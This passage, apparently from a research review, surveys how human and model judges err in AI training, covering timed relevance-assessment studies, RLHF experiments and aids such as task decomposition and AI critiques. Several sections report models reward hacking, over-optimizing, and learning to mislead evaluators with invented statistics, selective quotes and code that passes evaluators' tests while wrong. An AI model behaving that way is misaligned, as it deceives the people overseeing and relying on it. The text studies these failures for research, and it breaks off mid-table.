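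A model acting as the expert may also have different blind spots from a human expert. It might catch an invented quotation that a tired historian would miss, or reward stock phrases that the historian would find empty. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a policy trained on a model's judgments can learn to exploit that model's weaknesses. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example from a system that looks for defects. After a change to its instructions made the system use a model judge's preferred vocabulary, the judge passed 80% of its explanations, up from 23%, but the share of reported defects that were real didn't change.

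For the research plans, recovering 100% of the gain means only that Opus 4.5 rated the new plans as highly as those from direct training. Nobody ran the experiments to see which plans worked. Judging a plan by reading it may be hard even for a specialist, so the expert's score could differ from the intended goal in ways that neither training method would reveal.

Replacing the model with people would also take a lot of time. If a researcher needed half an hour to read a plan and write a critique, the first 3,000 judgments alone would take 1,500 hours. A person's critiques would probably be shorter and less uniform than the model's, and Ye and Benton didn't test how much detail the proxy needs.

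Each method had only one or two runs, and over-optimization began at different points in runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. So the small difference between rubrics and the uncorrected proxy on research plans might reverse in another run. The difference between 8% and 80% on stories is much harder to explain by chance.

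## Experiments that compare quick and slow judgments

Several studies timed people as they judged fixed sets of documents and questions, and compared quick answers with more careful ones to measure the human mistakes that simulated judges leave out.

### Time limits for crowd workers

Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, paid crowd workers, who do small tasks online, to judge how relevant news articles were to a topic. They compared the answers with grades that six master's students of information studies had given the same articles on a four-point scale. Their main measure was Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

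kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of the articles and would agree on 50% by guessing, kappa is 0.6.

With no time limit, the median judgment took about 13 seconds, though a few took around ten minutes. Judgments that took roughly 5 to 25 seconds agreed best with the students' grades. A majority vote of five workers gave a kappa of 0.50 in the US and 0.47 in India.

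The researchers then tried two kinds of time limit. With the first, the article disappeared after 15 or 30 seconds but workers could answer sooner, and agreement with the students' grades barely changed. With the second, the article stayed on the screen for a set time and workers couldn't move on early, and agreement rose. Each article in the second version got about 150 seconds of attention in total, which the researchers divided into many short looks or a few long ones.

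| Seconds per look | Answers combined | Kappa, US workers | Kappa, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 25 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 15 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 16.7 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 6 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Agreement peaked at 30 seconds in the US and 25 seconds in India, so Maddalena and colleagues put the best time limit at 25 to 30 seconds. But the scores fluctuate a lot, and the articles covered only five topics. Twenty-five judgments of six seconds each did as well as six judgments of 25 seconds each in the US, but much worse in India. The US result suggests that many hasty judgments can substitute for fewer careful ones.

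A time limit may improve judgments because workers without one don't always spend the extra time judging. The researchers suspected that many workers who took over 30 seconds had spent most of that time on something else. Workers who are paid a fixed amount per answer can also earn more by rushing. A fixed viewing time removes that incentive, which may be why it worked better than a limit that let people answer early. The experiments don't test these explanations separately.

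Other evidence suggests that care matters as well as time. In *The Many Benefits of Annotator Rationales for Relevance Judgments*, McDonnell, Kutlu and colleagues asked some crowd workers to support each relevance judgment by pasting in two or three sentences from the web page. A single worker's accuracy against official judgments was 80% with this requirement and 65% without it, even though the researchers ignored the pasted sentences when scoring. A longer account of the study, *Why Is That Relevant?* by McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, reports that experienced workers took 29 seconds per page with the requirement and 27 without it. Two extra seconds can hardly explain a 15-point difference in accuracy. The requirement probably made people look for evidence, and it may also have deterred workers who just wanted to click through.

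Time limits may suit some topics better than others. In the time-limit experiments, agreement was lowest on the two most technical topics, carbon monoxide poisoning and eye damage from ultraviolet light. Workers may have found these topics hard to judge, a difficulty that a time limit would not remove.

### What extra seconds change

*The Effects of Time Constraints and Document Excerpts on Relevance Assessing Behavior* (Rahbariasl, 2018) describes a similar laboratory test. Each of 48 participants judged 120 news articles, half of them relevant, across six topics, with a limit of 15, 30 or 60 seconds per article. They could answer before the time ran out.

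| Limit | Average time taken | Accuracy | Relevant articles accepted | Non-relevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 70% | 68% | 30% |
| 30 seconds | 12.3 seconds | 70% | 64% | 26% |
| 60 seconds | 17.0 seconds | 72% | 64% | 23% |

The differences in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and Rahbariasl concludes that time limits speed up judging with little effect on its quality. But the false positive rate (last column) fell from 30% to 23% when people had more time, and that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy hardly changed because people with more time accepted fewer relevant articles as well as fewer irrelevant ones.

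In relevance feedback, false positives cause query drift. In this experiment, about 31% of the articles that people accepted under the 15-second limit were non-relevant, compared with 26% under the 60-second limit. Most searches involve a smaller proportion of relevant articles. If only one in ten were relevant, and people accepted relevant and non-relevant articles at the same rates as in the experiment, 80% of the accepted articles would be non-relevant under the 15-second limit and 76% under the 60-second limit. The longer limit would help, but the feedback would still be poor.

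The experiment also mostly compares fast judgments with other fast judgments, because people allowed 60 seconds used only 17 on average. Rahbariasl compares the results with an earlier laboratory study by Smucker and Jethani, in which people spent 27 seconds per document on the same topics and accepted only 5% of the non-relevant ones. That study used different documents and required participants to pass a qualifying test, so the extra ten seconds may not explain the low acceptance rate.

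Half of the articles in Rahbariasl's experiment appeared only as paragraph-long excerpts. People judged these in 10.6 seconds on average, compared with 14.9 seconds for full articles, and were about as accurate (72% versus 70%). *Time-Limits and Summaries for Faster Relevance Assessing* (2019), which covers 60 participants, also found that short summaries sped up judging without significantly affecting quality. Participants liked summaries with a 60-second limit best, so people may not need a countdown to work quickly if they have less to read.

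An excerpt helps only if it contains the passage a reader needs to judge the article. In Rahbariasl's experiment, the software that picked the excerpts had been trained on official relevance judgments, which nobody has at the start of a real search. Even so, the benefit varied by topic. Accuracy was higher with excerpts than with full articles on police dogs (80% against 63%), but lower on radio waves and brain cancer (62% against 70%). A reader judging an article on the second topic has to find where it connects radio waves to brain cancer, and a one-paragraph excerpt may not include that.

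Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, used simulated feedback to test even shorter excerpts. They found that continuous active learning reached comparable accuracy with less effort when the reviewer judged single sentences instead of whole documents. The saving depends on the reasonable assumption that a sentence takes less time to judge than a document.

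### From a first guess to a considered answer

These time limits were all too short for people to do research. Evans and colleagues allowed several minutes and recorded how each person's answer changed during that time.

The experiments used two kinds of question. Estimation questions asked, for example, whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and participants had to work out an answer without looking anything up. The other questions asked whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and participants could search the web. Participants answered both kinds with a probability.

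On estimation questions, participants gave a first answer within 15 seconds. They then had 60 more seconds to revise it and another 180 after that. For political claims, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, or eight minutes in total. Participants could use less time, so some "slow" answers took under 30 seconds.

In a pilot study with crowd workers, the researchers struggled to find a payment scheme that rewarded honest effort without tempting people to look up answers to the estimation questions. For the main study, they instead recruited volunteers who wanted to get better at judging probabilities. The volunteers gave 18,577 answers to 2,379 estimation questions and 7,974 answers about 1,769 political claims.

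First answers were often close to 50%, and people grew more confident in one direction or the other as they thought. Those who were confident from the start seldom changed their minds. Slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

#### Predicting the slow answers

Evans and colleagues then asked whether software could predict slow answers after training mostly on fast ones. They had a slow answer for every fast one, so they hid many of the slow answers from the software to imitate a cheaper dataset. They scored each method by its mean squared error:

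error = average of (person's slow answer − predicted slow answer)²

If someone's slow answer is 80% and the software predicts 60%, the squared error is 0.04. One of the two best methods was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and estimated how they change with time. It didn't use information about who gave an answer or what the question was about.

| Slow answers hidden during training | Error on estimation questions | Error on political claims |
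|---|---|---|
| None | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| About 90% | 0.107 | 0.126 |
| About 97% | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |

The regression's advantage over always predicting 50% was small even with every slow answer available. With 97% of the slow answers hidden, the regression kept about 60% of that advantage on estimation questions and about 70% on political claims. On estimation questions, the typical miss (the square root of the error) was 31 percentage points with every slow answer available, 34 with 97% hidden, and 37 for always predicting 50%.

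When the software had to predict a person's slow answer, the researchers usually hid that person's fast answer too, so the regression relied mostly on what other people had said about the same question. The experiment therefore also didn't quite test whether a person's quick guess predicts their own considered answer.

A proxy that perfectly predicts people's slow answers would also reproduce their mistakes. The researchers also scored a hypothetical method that predicts everyone will give the correct answer with full confidence. Its error was 0.216 on estimation questions and 0.242 on political claims, far worse than always predicting 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong even after several minutes.

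#### Why the dataset fell short

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was unlikely to be a good testing ground, and gave three main reasons. Fast and slow answers were too similar. Differences in skill between participants were hard to tell apart from noise, and the best two-thirds may not have differed in skill at all. The dataset also had too few questions for the software to learn to predict from a question's wording whether people would find it difficult.

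The quick and slow answers were similar, which weakens the most encouraging result. If people rarely change their minds, a method can lose most of the slow answers and still keep most of the information. The result therefore provides little evidence about lectures that sound fine after 30 seconds but prove seriously flawed after five hours of checking.

They suggest choosing tasks that need more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, collecting more answers per person, and asking for something richer than a probability. They had tried a third task, in which researchers judged how useful a machine learning paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. The data from the first two tasks are public, in *Predicting Slow Judgments*, so others could test whether current language models extract more information from the questions' wording than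 the models of 2018 did.

### Going back over earlier feedback

People can also give a quick judgment and reconsider it later. This is especially useful in exploratory search, where users learn about the subject as they search and may no longer agree with marks they made ten minutes earlier.

Kangasrääsiö, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Interactive Modeling of Concept Drift and Errors in Relevance Feedback*, built a search tool for this situation. Users rate keywords by dragging them toward or away from the center of a display. The tool fits a regression to the ratings and gives each one a weight, w, that depends on how well it fits with the others:

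rating ~ Normal(predicted relevance, σ² / w)

A rating with a weight of 0.5 counts half as much as one with a weight of 1. A timeline shows the user's past ratings and highlights those with low weights. The user can change or delete a highlighted rating, or lock it to confirm it.

The researchers first tested the model with simulated users who searched a collection of 2,000 newsgroup messages and made mistakes in about 10% of their ratings. Without corrections from the user, the weights gave no clear benefit over treating all ratings as equally accurate. With so few ratings, the model cannot always distinguish a mistake from an unusual but sincere preference.

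When the simulated user fixed highlighted mistakes and also confirmed highlighted ratings that were correct, the results approached those of a model that was told which ratings were right. When the user fixed mistakes but did not confirm correct ratings, the model kept highlighting the same correct rating and did worse than a simpler model that highlighted ratings at random.

Eighteen students then tried the tool, and the researchers analyzed the results for 16 of them. Each student spent 20 minutes on one essay task with the new tool and 20 minutes on another with a simpler version. On a five-point scale, they rated the ease of noticing their own mistakes at 3.5 with the new tool and 2.9 with the simpler one, but this difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.09). The new tool's advantage was clearer for discovering new items (4.6 against 4.1, p = 0.02), although with 29 questions in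 all, one or two such results might appear by chance. The study didn't check whether the students' revised ratings were more accurate.

A second person can also reconsider a judgment. McDonnell and colleagues showed reviewers a first worker's answer and the excerpt the worker had pasted in. One worker had rated a page about dog adoption definitely not relevant to a search for dogs to adopt, but had pasted in a passage offering dogs for adoption. The reviewer guessed that the rating was a slip and corrected it. Accuracy rose from 80% for a single worker to 85% with one reviewer and 96% with four. Combining the answers of five workers who had supplied excerpts, without reviewers, gave 92%.

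### When careful judges disagree

Each of these studies scores quick judgments against a standard, usually someone else's more careful judgment. For the political claims, the standard was the verdict of professional fact-checkers, which Evans and colleagues describe as an especially slow judgment by an expert. Careful judges sometimes disagree, so part of what looks like error in a quick judgment may be a difference of opinion.

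The news articles in the time-limit experiments had two sets of careful grades, one from the master's students and one from official assessors. The two sets agreed with a kappa of 0.77 when marginally relevant articles counted as relevant, and 0.55 when they didn't. Because the two sets differed, the crowd workers could not have agreed fully with both under any time limit.

Rahbariasl cites other comparisons between people who wrote search topics and people who later judged documents for those topics. Agreement was below 50% in one study and 79% in another. The hired judges had only a written description of what the topic writers wanted, and they might not have learned the rest even with more reading time.

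In a pilot study, McDonnell and colleagues couldn't tell whether their crowd workers or the official judgments were right. The workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official judgments. That researcher studied the official judgments closely and still couldn't explain them, so the team switched to a different dataset. They point out that a short justification for each official judgment might have resolved the disagreement.

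### Accuracy on documents that nobody optimized

The outputs of a policy trained to win approval won't resemble a fair sample of the documents in these studies. This matters because people's accuracy can depend heavily on which documents they see, and Rahbariasl's experiment gives some idea of how much.

Search systems had tended to rank half of the study's non-relevant articles high and the other half low. People wrongly accepted 34% of the high-ranked ones and 14% of the low-ranked ones. They also recognized 77% of the relevant articles that the systems ranked high, but 57% of those ranked low. People and search systems tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because articles with many words related to the topic mislead both. If a search engine showed only the high-ranked articles, the false positive rate would rise from an average of 24% to 34% with the same judges and time limits.

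Those systems hadn't learned from the participants' approval, and a policy that has learned from approval can do much more damage. Suppose reviewers accept 10% of ordinary false claims but 95% of those that come with a convincing invented source. If 2% of the false claims in a test set have such a source, the reviewers accept about 12% of the false claims in the set. Once a policy learns to invent a convincing source for every false claim, the same reviewers accept 95% of its false claims.

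## Experiments that train models on people's judgments

Researchers can train a policy on real people's judgments to find out whether it learns to exploit human mistakes. These experiments are expensive, so many of the results below come from a single training run each.

### Clips that take seconds to judge

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without seeing the score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips. They could choose the better clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. They took three to five seconds on average to answer.

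The reward model scored each moment and added up the scores within each clip. The Bradley-Terry model converted the difference between two clips' totals into the probability that a person would prefer one to the other. A contractor therefore never had to judge a whole game, and the agent learned to earn a high total over a long stretch of play. This method suits tasks in which an observer can recognize progress within a second or two.

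On eight robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained on 5,500 comparisons per game improved substantially in most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, which they made themselves in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), writing a formula that rewarded backflips took two hours and produced a less elegant result.

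To measure the effect of human error, Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a simulated judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robotics tasks, human comparisons ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to equally useful. In the games, 5,500 human comparisons often did about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Random mistakes in about 11% of comparisons would cause a difference of that size, according to the bound that Chowdhury and colleagues derived. But mistakes may not be the only cause, because contractors also differed from one another and worked at an uneven pace, which concentrated the labels in certain stages of training.

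Agents sometimes learned better from people's judgments than from the true reward. In the racing game Enduro, the score rewards passing other cars, which an untrained agent rarely manages by chance. Contractors also rewarded progress toward passing a car, so the agent could learn before it was able to pass one.

To limit the effect of careless clicks, the reward model was also trained on the assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time, so even the most surprising choice has a predicted probability of at least 5%. If the model scores clip A 4 points above clip B and someone chooses B, this assumption cuts the correction to about a quarter of its usual size. But the model also learns more slowly from a careful person who has noticed a real mistake.

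### Old labels and a misleading view

In another test, the agents received all their comparisons at the start of training. Although the simulated judge made no mistakes, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long volleys that repeated the same moves. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only part of the true reward, because the agents' later play differed from the clips in the early comparisons. They conclude that people need to keep giving feedback as the agents learn.

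Fresh comparisons help less if people can't tell what they are looking at. In the game Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, while an agent trained on simulated comparisons eventually performed almost as well as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suggest that short clips of Qbert are confusing.

Longer clips provide more context but take longer to judge. With very short clips, people spent much of their time working out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

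To solve the problem of the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object, OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could easily estimate depth.

### Summaries and the copying shortcut

Summaries take more work to judge than video clips because the evaluator has to read the original text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2 on both easy and difficult writing tasks.

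The easy tasks were to continue a story in a happier or more descriptive style. After 5,000 judgments, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happier style and 86% in the more descriptive style. Using 20,000 judgments didn't improve the results. Collecting all the judgments at the start worked as well as collecting them during training.

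For summaries, the researchers collected 60,000 judgments for each of two datasets, one of Reddit posts and one of news articles. Labelers read the text and chose the best of four summaries. The researchers collected labels continuously and retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning. For about 65% of texts, labelers preferred this policy's summaries to those of a policy trained on labels collected at the start, though results varied enough between training runs to make this comparison uncertain.

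The trained model copied most of the sentences in its summaries straight from the source, 71% for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the source to the model's summary for 55% of posts and 60% of articles.

Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. A model trained to imitate human-written summaries paraphrased more, but only 8 of its Reddit summaries and 19 of its news summaries passed the same check.

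The instructions told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was an easy way for the model to earn a high reward. Ziegler and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to human-written summaries. They suspect that some labelers worked faster by treating copying as a sign of accuracy. They infer this from the labelers' choices, not from how long the labelers took.

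Agreement rates offer some evidence that the labelers shared a standard that the researchers didn't. Two people guessing which of four Reddit summaries was best would agree 25% of the time. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, a labeler and a researcher 38%, and two researchers 61%. However, the 38% figure had a margin of error of 5 points, so the 8-point gap between it and the 46% figure could be partly chance. On the happy stories, labelers agreed with researchers slightly more often than with one another.

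Collecting labels continuously made it harder to catch poor labeling in time. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labels, tested its workers with questions that trusted labelers had already answered. But by the time a worker failed, the reward model might already have learned from that worker's other answers.

A software error could make even correct judgments push the model in the wrong direction. In one run on the happy stories, a bug reversed the sign of the reward. Labelers were following instructions to reject sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggest giving every labeler a way to stop a training run.

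### Closer work with the labelers

Several of the same researchers later worked on *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), for which the team collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. This time, they sent the comparisons to labelers in large batches and retrained their models on all the labels collected so far, which gave them more time to check the labels before using them.

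The researchers also gave the labelers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, commented regularly on their work, and tracked how often the labelers' judgments agreed with their own. A good summary had to convey the post faithfully to someone who could read only the summary.

Labelers in this study chose between two summaries, so guessing would produce 50% agreement. The kappa formula allows a rough comparison with the earlier study, in which labelers chose from four.

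| Who judged the Reddit summaries | Ziegler and colleagues | Kappa | Stiennon and colleagues | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A labeler and a researcher | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

Researchers agreed with one another about equally in both studies after correcting for chance, but labelers agreed with researchers much more in the second. This suggests that the closer supervision worked, although choosing the best of four summaries is a slightly different task from choosing the better of two.

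Summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback beat the human-written ones in about 70% of comparisons, or about 65% after adjusting for their greater length. A feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters also did better than a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, winning 61% of its comparisons with human-written summaries while the larger model won 43%.

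Careful labeling didn't prevent over-optimization. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and asked labelers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. The summaries improved with light optimization but got worse with heavier optimization, until people tended to prefer those with lower rewards. Gao and colleagues later measured the same rise and fall in detail with simulated judges.

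The final reward model also favored longer summaries more than people did. When labelers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

### What else could explain the better summaries

Stiennon and colleagues report that the training labels took thousands of hours. Even 2,000 hours would be nearly two minutes per comparison, well over the 30 seconds a fast judgment takes. But neither study varied the time per comparison alone, and the two studies differed in many other ways.

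The second study used larger models and started from one that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. This starting point alone can greatly reduce copying. When Ziegler and colleagues tried it, the share of sentences copied whole fell from 71% to 6% for Reddit and from 98% to 30% for news. Their labelers still preferred the model that copied more for 80% of Reddit posts and 74% of news articles. So the starting point could explain why the later model copied less, but not why the later labelers liked its summaries.

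The texts also differed. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit posts on subjects most people can understand, and kept only those with human-written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or parts of words). They limited the model's summaries to a similar length. Ziegler and colleagues allowed up to 75 tokens, so their labelers may have preferred copied sentences partly because those gave more detail.

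Choosing copied text isn't always a mistake. In the second study, the labelers Stiennon and colleagues trained also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked these choices. On Reddit posts, however, simple copying did badly in that study, while labelers in the first study had preferred the opening sentences to the human-written summary 97% of the time. The evidence that labelers relied on a poor shortcut is therefore stronger for Reddit posts than for news.

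Researchers could isolate the effect of judging time by asking the same labelers to compare the same summaries under short and long time limits, then training one policy on each set of labels. They could test the effect of supervision separately by fixing the time limit and varying how closely they check the labelers' work.

### Wrong answers that people accept

Summaries have no single correct answer, so it is hard to tell whether people have become worse at judging them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used tasks with known answers to compare people's approval with correctness before and after the model's training.

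In one task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Earlier readers with no time limit had established which answer was correct. In the other task, the policy had to write programs that could pass an average of 34 tests per problem. The policies were open models with about 7 billion parameters.

Wen and colleagues trained policies with three different rewards:

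- For the passages, a task-specific reward model learned from human judgments of answers and arguments. The people who made these judgments had no time limit.
- A general reward model for the passages learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and choose between two models' answers.
- For programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

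Wen and colleagues then sampled 250 questions for each task and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and answering questions had three minutes for each question about a passage. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

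| Measure | Passages, task-specific reward | Passages, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, people accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. Their overall error rate was 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

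Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate didn't rise because the model failed different questions. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after the model's training, depending on the reward, so the results aren't due to a few gullible people. The evaluators also seemed to try as hard as before, since they used the full three minutes for the passages both times, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds.

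Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to reject because some contradicted themselves and others cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and made better use of invented statistics or selective quotations. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace, so most evaluators could not have read the whole passage in three minutes and had to judge from part of the evidence, as in Lang and colleagues' theory.

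After training, the model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while its wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. In one example, the program from before training passed 58.3% of the official tests and the program from after training passed only 26.8%, but the later program passed every test the evaluator tried. It was also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on running tests than on following its logic. Across the wrong programs, training led to fewer helper functions and more complicated code.

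Earlier researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, then used a model's internal activity to detect those programs almost perfectly. But a similar automated method did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' trained model.

### What the study doesn't isolate

People in this experiment worked under time limits when they tested the trained models, but none of the rewards came from judgments made under those limits. The task-specific reward model learned from untimed judgments, and the programming reward automatically imitated evaluators' habits. The experiment therefore can't show that hurried labels made the models misleading.

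The study also doesn't show how many mistakes evaluators would have avoided with more time, such as an hour for each passage, because every evaluator had the same time limit for a given task. More time might help less with programs if evaluators spent it writing additional simple tests. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators only whether the output was correct, and suggest that more detailed feedback might be harder to exploit.

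Models trained directly on correctness for comparison became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that flaws in the reward were a cause of the misleading answers, since optimization with an accurate reward did much less harm. But perfect knowledge of the answers is a much stronger correction than a few more minutes of human judgment.

### A dispute over what the models could see

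Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found that the original code had cut the passages to 482 tokens during training, less than a tenth of their average length. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to check the shortened passages, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

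The reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the passage. The policy therefore usually couldn't work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it. The policy had little chance to get a higher reward by being correct, but could still get one by sounding convincing. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

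Chandna and colleagues repeated the passage experiment with the general reward model. Using roughly the original setup, they got a similar result, with the reward rising and correctness falling slightly. They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passages, switching to a newer model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because the original could not handle such long texts. They also revised the instructions and had the policy explain its reasoning before answering. With these changes, correctness rose from 49% to 72%.

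When the researchers went back to short passages and kept the other changes, correctness stayed near chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The full passages therefore seem to account for most of the improvement. The newer model or the new instructions must have stopped the decline, but the researchers didn't test these two changes separately.

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They considered a reward model without the passage a realistic imitation of human judgment, because people with limited time can't check a long passage either. They added that training software often shortens texts and that many companies may lack the computing power to avoid this. Chandna and colleagues objected that the original paper didn't mention these restrictions, and that the human judges in the earlier work it drew on had other help in checking an argument.

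The reply justifies hiding the passage from the reward model but not from the policy, which can read the passage even when the evaluator is hurried. A company might still shorten the policy's text to save money. But if most questions depended on the missing text, the policy would learn little about answering correctly, however good the human judgments were.

The new experiment leaves the human results mostly untested, because Chandna and colleagues didn't ask people to judge their improved model's answers or retrain models with the task-specific or programming reward. The original measurements still show that people accepted more wrong answers from those particular models. They are weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, especially when the policy has enough information to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback can create an incentive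 to mislead people.

Greater accuracy could lead people to accept fewer mistakes in total, even if each wrong answer became more convincing. Suppose a model is wrong 51% of the time and people accept 46.7% of its wrong answers, as they did before training with the general reward. Accepted mistakes then make up about 24% of all its answers. If training on full passages cut wrong answers to 28% but led people to accept 70.2% of them, accepted mistakes would fall to about 20% of all answers.

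## Experiments that make hard judgments easier

Wen and colleagues gave people three minutes to check an argument about a 5,000-token passage, which was too little time to read the passage. Researchers have tried to make such judgments easier by dividing the work into parts, pointing out possible errors, having two AI systems argue opposite sides, or waiting until the results are known. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) expect people to need more help because human evaluation costs more as models reason for longer and take more steps.

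Most of these experiments measured only whether people judged more accurately. Few trained a policy on the improved judgments and checked whether the policy improved, although the simulated-judge experiments found that a judge's accuracy poorly predicts how well it trains a policy.

### Judging a book in parts

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged over 100,000 words. A labeler needed over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour more to summarize it. The researchers collected about 100,000 judgments and example summaries, and estimate that the same labeling time would have covered at most 2,000 whole books.

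They used task decomposition, which means splitting a task into smaller ones whose answers help with the whole:

1. Software cuts the book into about 200 sections of roughly 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarizes each section in up to 128 tokens.
3. The software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the combined text.
4. The process repeats, usually for two more levels, until one summary covers the whole book.

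Labelers wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries at every level. The researchers trained the model on these comparisons with RLHF. At the lowest level, a labeler took about 2.5 minutes to read a section and 1.5 minutes to make each comparison. Labelers usually made three comparisons per section, which brought the average to 1.8 minutes.

Above the lowest level, labelers compared each summary with the shorter summaries it was made from, without looking at the book. The researchers also rewarded each summary separately, so a bad summary of the whole book didn't lower the reward for the section summaries that caused the problem.

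This experiment measured the final policy, which most work on aids to judgment does not do. For each of 40 popular books from 2020, two labelers read the book and rated summaries of the whole book from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, but its summaries were much worse on average than human-written ones.

Training on only a book's opening sections and the summary combining them worked about as well as training on every level of summary, so the model could apply what it had learned from judgments of small parts to a whole book. Wu and colleagues considered it infeasible to train a policy on whole-book judgments and didn't run that comparison, so nobody knows how much dividing the task into parts reduced quality.

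Decomposition can remove the context needed to understand a passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks a character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. A labeler who read only that passage could easily make the same mistake. Decomposition can also miss a resentment that builds up through small details, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary.

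Errors build up between levels too. If each of four levels preserved 90% of the important facts, only about 66% would reach the final summary. Labelers rated whole-book summaries lower than the summaries at any single step. A labeler at an upper level can't catch a false marriage proposal if the summary below already contains it. Labelers also agreed with one another less often when working from less coherent summaries.

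Wu and colleagues suggest letting labelers consult the original text when the summaries are confusing. Their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, while current models can read a whole novel. That removes one reason to divide the book, but people still can't spend 12 hours reading before each judgment.

### Pointing out possible errors

Several of the same researchers next tried using a model to find errors for people to check. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), the model wrote critiques, short comments that each describe a flaw. For example, one summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the setting was a video game. A labeler can check this by finding the word "Minecraft" in the story, which is easier than noticing the flaw unaided.

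Labelers looked for flaws in summaries of texts about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long, with no time limit. Some also saw eight critiques from the model. Other labelers had written summaries with a deliberate flaw that was hard to detect, so that there would be a known error to find. These writers later checked whether anyone had found the flaw and whether the other criticisms were valid.

| Measure | No help | With AI critiques |
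|---|---|---|
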